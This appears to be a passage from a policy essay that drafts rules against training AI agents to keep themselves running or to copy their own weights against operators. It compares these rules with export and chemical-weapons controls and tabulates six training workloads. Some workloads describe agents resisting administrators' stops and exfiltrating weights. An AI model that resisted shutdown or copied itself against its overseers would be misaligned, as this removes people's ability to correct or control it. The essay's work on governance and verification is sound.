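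The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 agreement defined intrusion software by what it does. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), which proposed American rules to carry out the agreement, describes it as software made or altered to hide from monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to "defeat" a computer's built-in protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter how a program normally runs so that the program follows outside instructions. The definition doesn't mention who is using the software or whether the computer's owner agreed.

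The control applied to the tools around such software, not to the software itself. It covered products for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it. The American proposal acknowledged that this included proprietary research into software vulnerabilities and penetration testing products, which security firms use to break into a client's network with permission. Under the proposal, exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the control implicitly extended to vulnerabilities and the methods of exploiting them, which were previously unregulated.

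The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, received almost 300 comments on its proposal, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters said that the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, that they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate security work, and that the control on technology could cripple research. The United States went back to the other states in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text.

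The revised text changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", a narrower term for directing software that is already on somebody's machine. It exempted technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. It also exempted products that only deliver software updates, as long as the system's owner or administrator authorises each update. The negotiators had first based the rule on a technique, and had to add purpose and consent to separate attackers from defenders.

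The United States went further in the same direction when it adopted the control in a rule published in October 2021. A new exception lets companies export most of these products to most countries without a licence, unless the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the product "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator of the information system". The bureau estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year of the newly listed items would qualify for the exception and 50 would need a licence application.

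*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that AI might prove as hard to control as cryptography, which also runs on ordinary hardware, has many legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm. The draft rule about stops avoids the worst mistake the Wassenaar states made in 2013 because it includes consent from the start. An agent that hides its files from an intruder would not break the rule. The Wassenaar states made a similar allowance even in 2013, when they excluded software that administrators or users install to track or recover their equipment, since such software may need to hide from a thief.

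### A prohibited purpose

Drafters could also ban the aim, whichever task a developer uses to pursue it. The rule could read: *No developer may train a model for the purpose of making it keep itself running, or copy itself, against its operator's wishes, except for research into that danger or protection against it.*

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, draws the line at intended purpose. Article II counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", a test lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is lawful in a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon if a state intends to gas people with it. The treaty covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", and the owner's consent makes no difference either.

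A rule based on purpose alone would be almost impossible to enforce. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for permitted purposes only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", so inspectors can compare what a factory makes with what it claims to do. Training tasks could be checked the same way. A company that sells agents to repair web shops has no obvious use for 4,000 tasks in which the agent hides from the shop's own administrator, whatever the company's engineers say they intended.

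Quantities are less informative for training than for chemicals. The treaty's definition of a weapons production facility leaves out plants that can make less than a tonne of the relevant chemicals a year. A rule about training would need a similar minimum, but nobody has measured how many tasks it takes to change an agent's behaviour.

The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon and uses separate lists, called schedules, to identify chemicals for routine verification. Each member must submit declarations within 30 days after the treaty takes effect for it, according to *Information About the Convention*, a summary by India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. A law on training could likewise ban a purpose and require developers to declare every self-referential task. Inspectors would then use the list to decide where to look first, but a stand-in would not become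 lawful by being left off it.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the chemical weapons treaty can't be a model for AI, because some industrial chemicals differ from weapons agents, whereas civilian and military AI are the same technology in different settings, and nobody can observe software from outside. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) replies, in effect, that chemicals pose similar problems and the treaty works anyway, even though its inspectors often find that harmful uses are hard to tell from legitimate ones and that production is easy to hide. The first paper's argument is strong when the task is repairing a web shop, because the developer's files might be identical whatever the purpose, but weaker when the task rewards hiding from a legitimate administrator, because few honest businesses need that.

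An inspector would need to see design documents, staff messages and the records of any later decision to give the agent its own weights. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with bans on AI research, and several provide evidence of purpose. Inspectors could interview researchers, as the chemical treaty already lets them interview people at factories. Companies could submit regular statements from five or more employees in different divisions that no forbidden work is under way. Governments could also pay whistleblowers. The American programme that Scher takes as a model gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

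The chemical treaty is also a warning that inspection powers can go unused. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher reports that no state has ever used this power, although the treaty has 193 members according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).

Developers would object to handing over their messages, and engineers might fear that a joke about an immortal agent could be used as evidence. Other critics would say that the rule doesn't cover careless companies. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governments should regulate military AI by "intended use and foreseeable effects" and not by the hardware behind it. Adding foreseeable effects to a rule on training would cover carelessness, but it could also cover much ordinary work, because by Omohundro's argument some self-protection is a foreseeable effect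 of almost any long task.

### Declared and supervised tests

A strict ban on self-referential tasks would outlaw some of the experiments needed to find out whether the ban is worthwhile. To compare a model that has learned to protect its own weights with one that has learned to protect another model's, somebody has to train the first. Drafters could allow for this: *A developer may reward a model in training for keeping itself running or copying itself only in a safety test that it declares beforehand and an outside inspector supervises.*

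The chemical treaty makes a similar exception for the most tightly controlled chemicals, those on its first schedule, which a "single small-scale facility" may produce for permitted purposes, including protection against chemical weapons. Scher also distinguishes banned research from controlled research, which people may do under monitoring. The draft treaty that his paper builds on, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors verify that permitted medium-scale training uses only approved methods.

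For a self-persistence test, the inspector would need to see the plan and task list before training starts. The inspector would also check that the machines have no internet connection and that the team deletes or locks up the trained weights afterwards. Constant supervision has precedent in dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

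University researchers might object because a small group with an open-weight model would face the same paperwork as a large company. Small groups would also be the hardest to police. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the technical innovations behind two leading models took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide, and he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. Some safety advocates would object that nobody should build a self-copying agent at all, because it could be stolen. The RepliBench and Palisade tests would need no permission under this rule, because they tested finished models without rewarding them in training.

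### How the rules treat the six workloads

The table applies each draft to the six training tasks from the earlier comparison. The self-reference rule appears without an exception for maintenance.

| Workload | Self-reference | Any model's weights | Resisting a stop | Purpose | Supervised tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Keep a web shop up | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Depends on intent | Not caught |
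| B. Keep another developer's model serving | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Depends on intent | Not caught |
| C. Keep the agent's own server up at the operator's request | Caught | Not caught | Not caught | Depends on intent | Caught |
| D. Keep a dummy service alive against an administrator | Not caught | Not caught | Caught | Depends on intent | Not caught |
| E. Copy another model against an administrator's wishes | Not caught | Caught | Caught | Depends on intent | Not caught |
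| F. Copy the agent's own weights against an administrator's wishes | Caught | Caught | Caught | Depends on intent | Depends on intent |

The purpose column has the same answer throughout because a developer could use even a web shop as a stand-in for the agent. An inspector would rarely question A without a revealing document or a whistleblower. A developer using F would need a good explanation from the start, though a researcher studying the danger could have one. In the last column, F is lawful only as a declared safety test, and the inspector would have to judge whether the developer really meant it as one.

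The self-reference rule prohibits C, the hospital's maintenance job, even though everyone involved wants it done. The rule about supervised tests also prohibits it, because routine maintenance isn't a safety test. An exception for maintenance requested by the operator would allow C under both rules.

The entries for D and E are the most contentious because security exercises can look just like them. The rule about stops allows the earlier exercise in which the agent resists an intruder using an administrator's stolen password, because the intruder isn't entitled to stop anything. To avoid also teaching the agent to resist real administrators, a careful developer would include some tasks in which the real administrator logs in, give the agent a way to check who it is, such as a signed message, and deduct points if the agent resists. An inspector could score attempts at both kinds of task to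 check that the score depends on who logged in.

In penetration testing, the agent plays the intruder and tries to keep its access while a simulated security team tries to remove it. In real tests, the client has agreed to the break-in, but the defenders may not know about it. A training task that includes only the defenders breaks the rule about stops, because they are entitled to remove the agent. The developer could add a simulated client who authorises the exercise, sets its limits and can end it at any time. The agent could then earn points for outlasting the defenders, but only if it stopped immediately when the client told it to. The drafters would have to write this arrangement into the rule, because otherwise the defenders would still count as people entitled to order a stop.

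An exercise like E would train the agent to steal another model's weights so that the developer can improve its security. The rule about any model's weights forbids this unless the simulated owner has agreed to the test. Drafters could borrow the Wassenaar solution and exempt authorised defensive work. Under the 2017 text, the exemption for vulnerability reports and incident response doesn't reduce the authorities' right to check compliance. A training rule could include the same condition so that a developer couldn't avoid inspection by calling a task defensive.

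An exemption can make the training legal, but it doesn't change what the model learns. A regulator could therefore require the developer to use a separate model for these exercises and keep it out of general products. Companies that only want to test their own locks could use an already trained agent instead, since the five rules apply only to training.
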